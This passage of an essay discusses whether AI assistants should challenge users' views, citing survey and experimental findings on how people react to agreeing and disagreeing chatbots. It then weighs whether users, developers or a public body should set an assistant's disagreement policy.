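People often say they want more disagreement from AI. *Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) describes a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77 percent of whom wished AI did a better job of providing alternative viewpoints and corrective information. The project also reports that social media is nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make people doubt their beliefs. Slachmuijlder concludes that the problem may lie less in what users want than in how companies design chatbots.

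But people may like the idea of being challenged more than the experience. Kim and colleagues' participants, for instance, were more satisfied with an agreeing ally than with a disagreeing opponent. People answering a survey question about "alternative viewpoints" may also think of other people's mistakes rather than their own.

How an assistant challenges a user seems to matter. Stray and colleagues found that people approved of a two-sided answer almost as much as one that took their side. Slachmuijlder notes that the listening chatbot in Hruschka and Appel's experiments increased people's intellectual humility, even though they knew they were talking with an AI. These results suggest that many users would accept an opposing argument if the assistant first showed that it understood theirs. An assistant could also ask, "Would you like the strongest argument against this?" That would tell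 users that a good objection exists while respecting Anthropic's worry about pushing people.

### Who should choose the policy

Users have a strong claim to choose how an assistant handles disagreement, because they know what help they want. A debater who needs a one-sided speech shouldn't have to read a survey of other views. The objection is that someone who always chooses an assistant that agrees with them also affects other people, for example by voting based on false beliefs. Most users will probably never change the settings, so whoever sets the default largely chooses for them.

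Developers can set a default, test it and fix it quickly, but they are unelected and have their own interests. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes the complaint that the sources of Anthropic's more specific guidelines are unclear. Shany also asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers examining the company critically. He still welcomes the document's publication, since outsiders can't criticize a rule they haven't seen.

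A public body would have a better claim to speak for everyone affected. But the government in power could use it to define neutrality in its own favour, which is also the worry about the US procurement rules. An elected majority might also choose a policy that protects its own views from challenge.

Developers could consult the public without giving a government control. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025, it drew on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI conceded that these studies did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. The company was also free to ignore the results.

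Dividing the choice among users, developers and an independent public body would weaken each objection. Users could choose the perspective they want in their own conversations, and developers could set and publish the default. The public body could check whether assistants follow the published rules, but would not write them. None of the three should be able to make an assistant present a refuted claim as an open question. The mother who asked about the vaccine may not trust the company, the regulator or the other users, but the assistant can link to the Danish study and explain how the researchers made the comparison.
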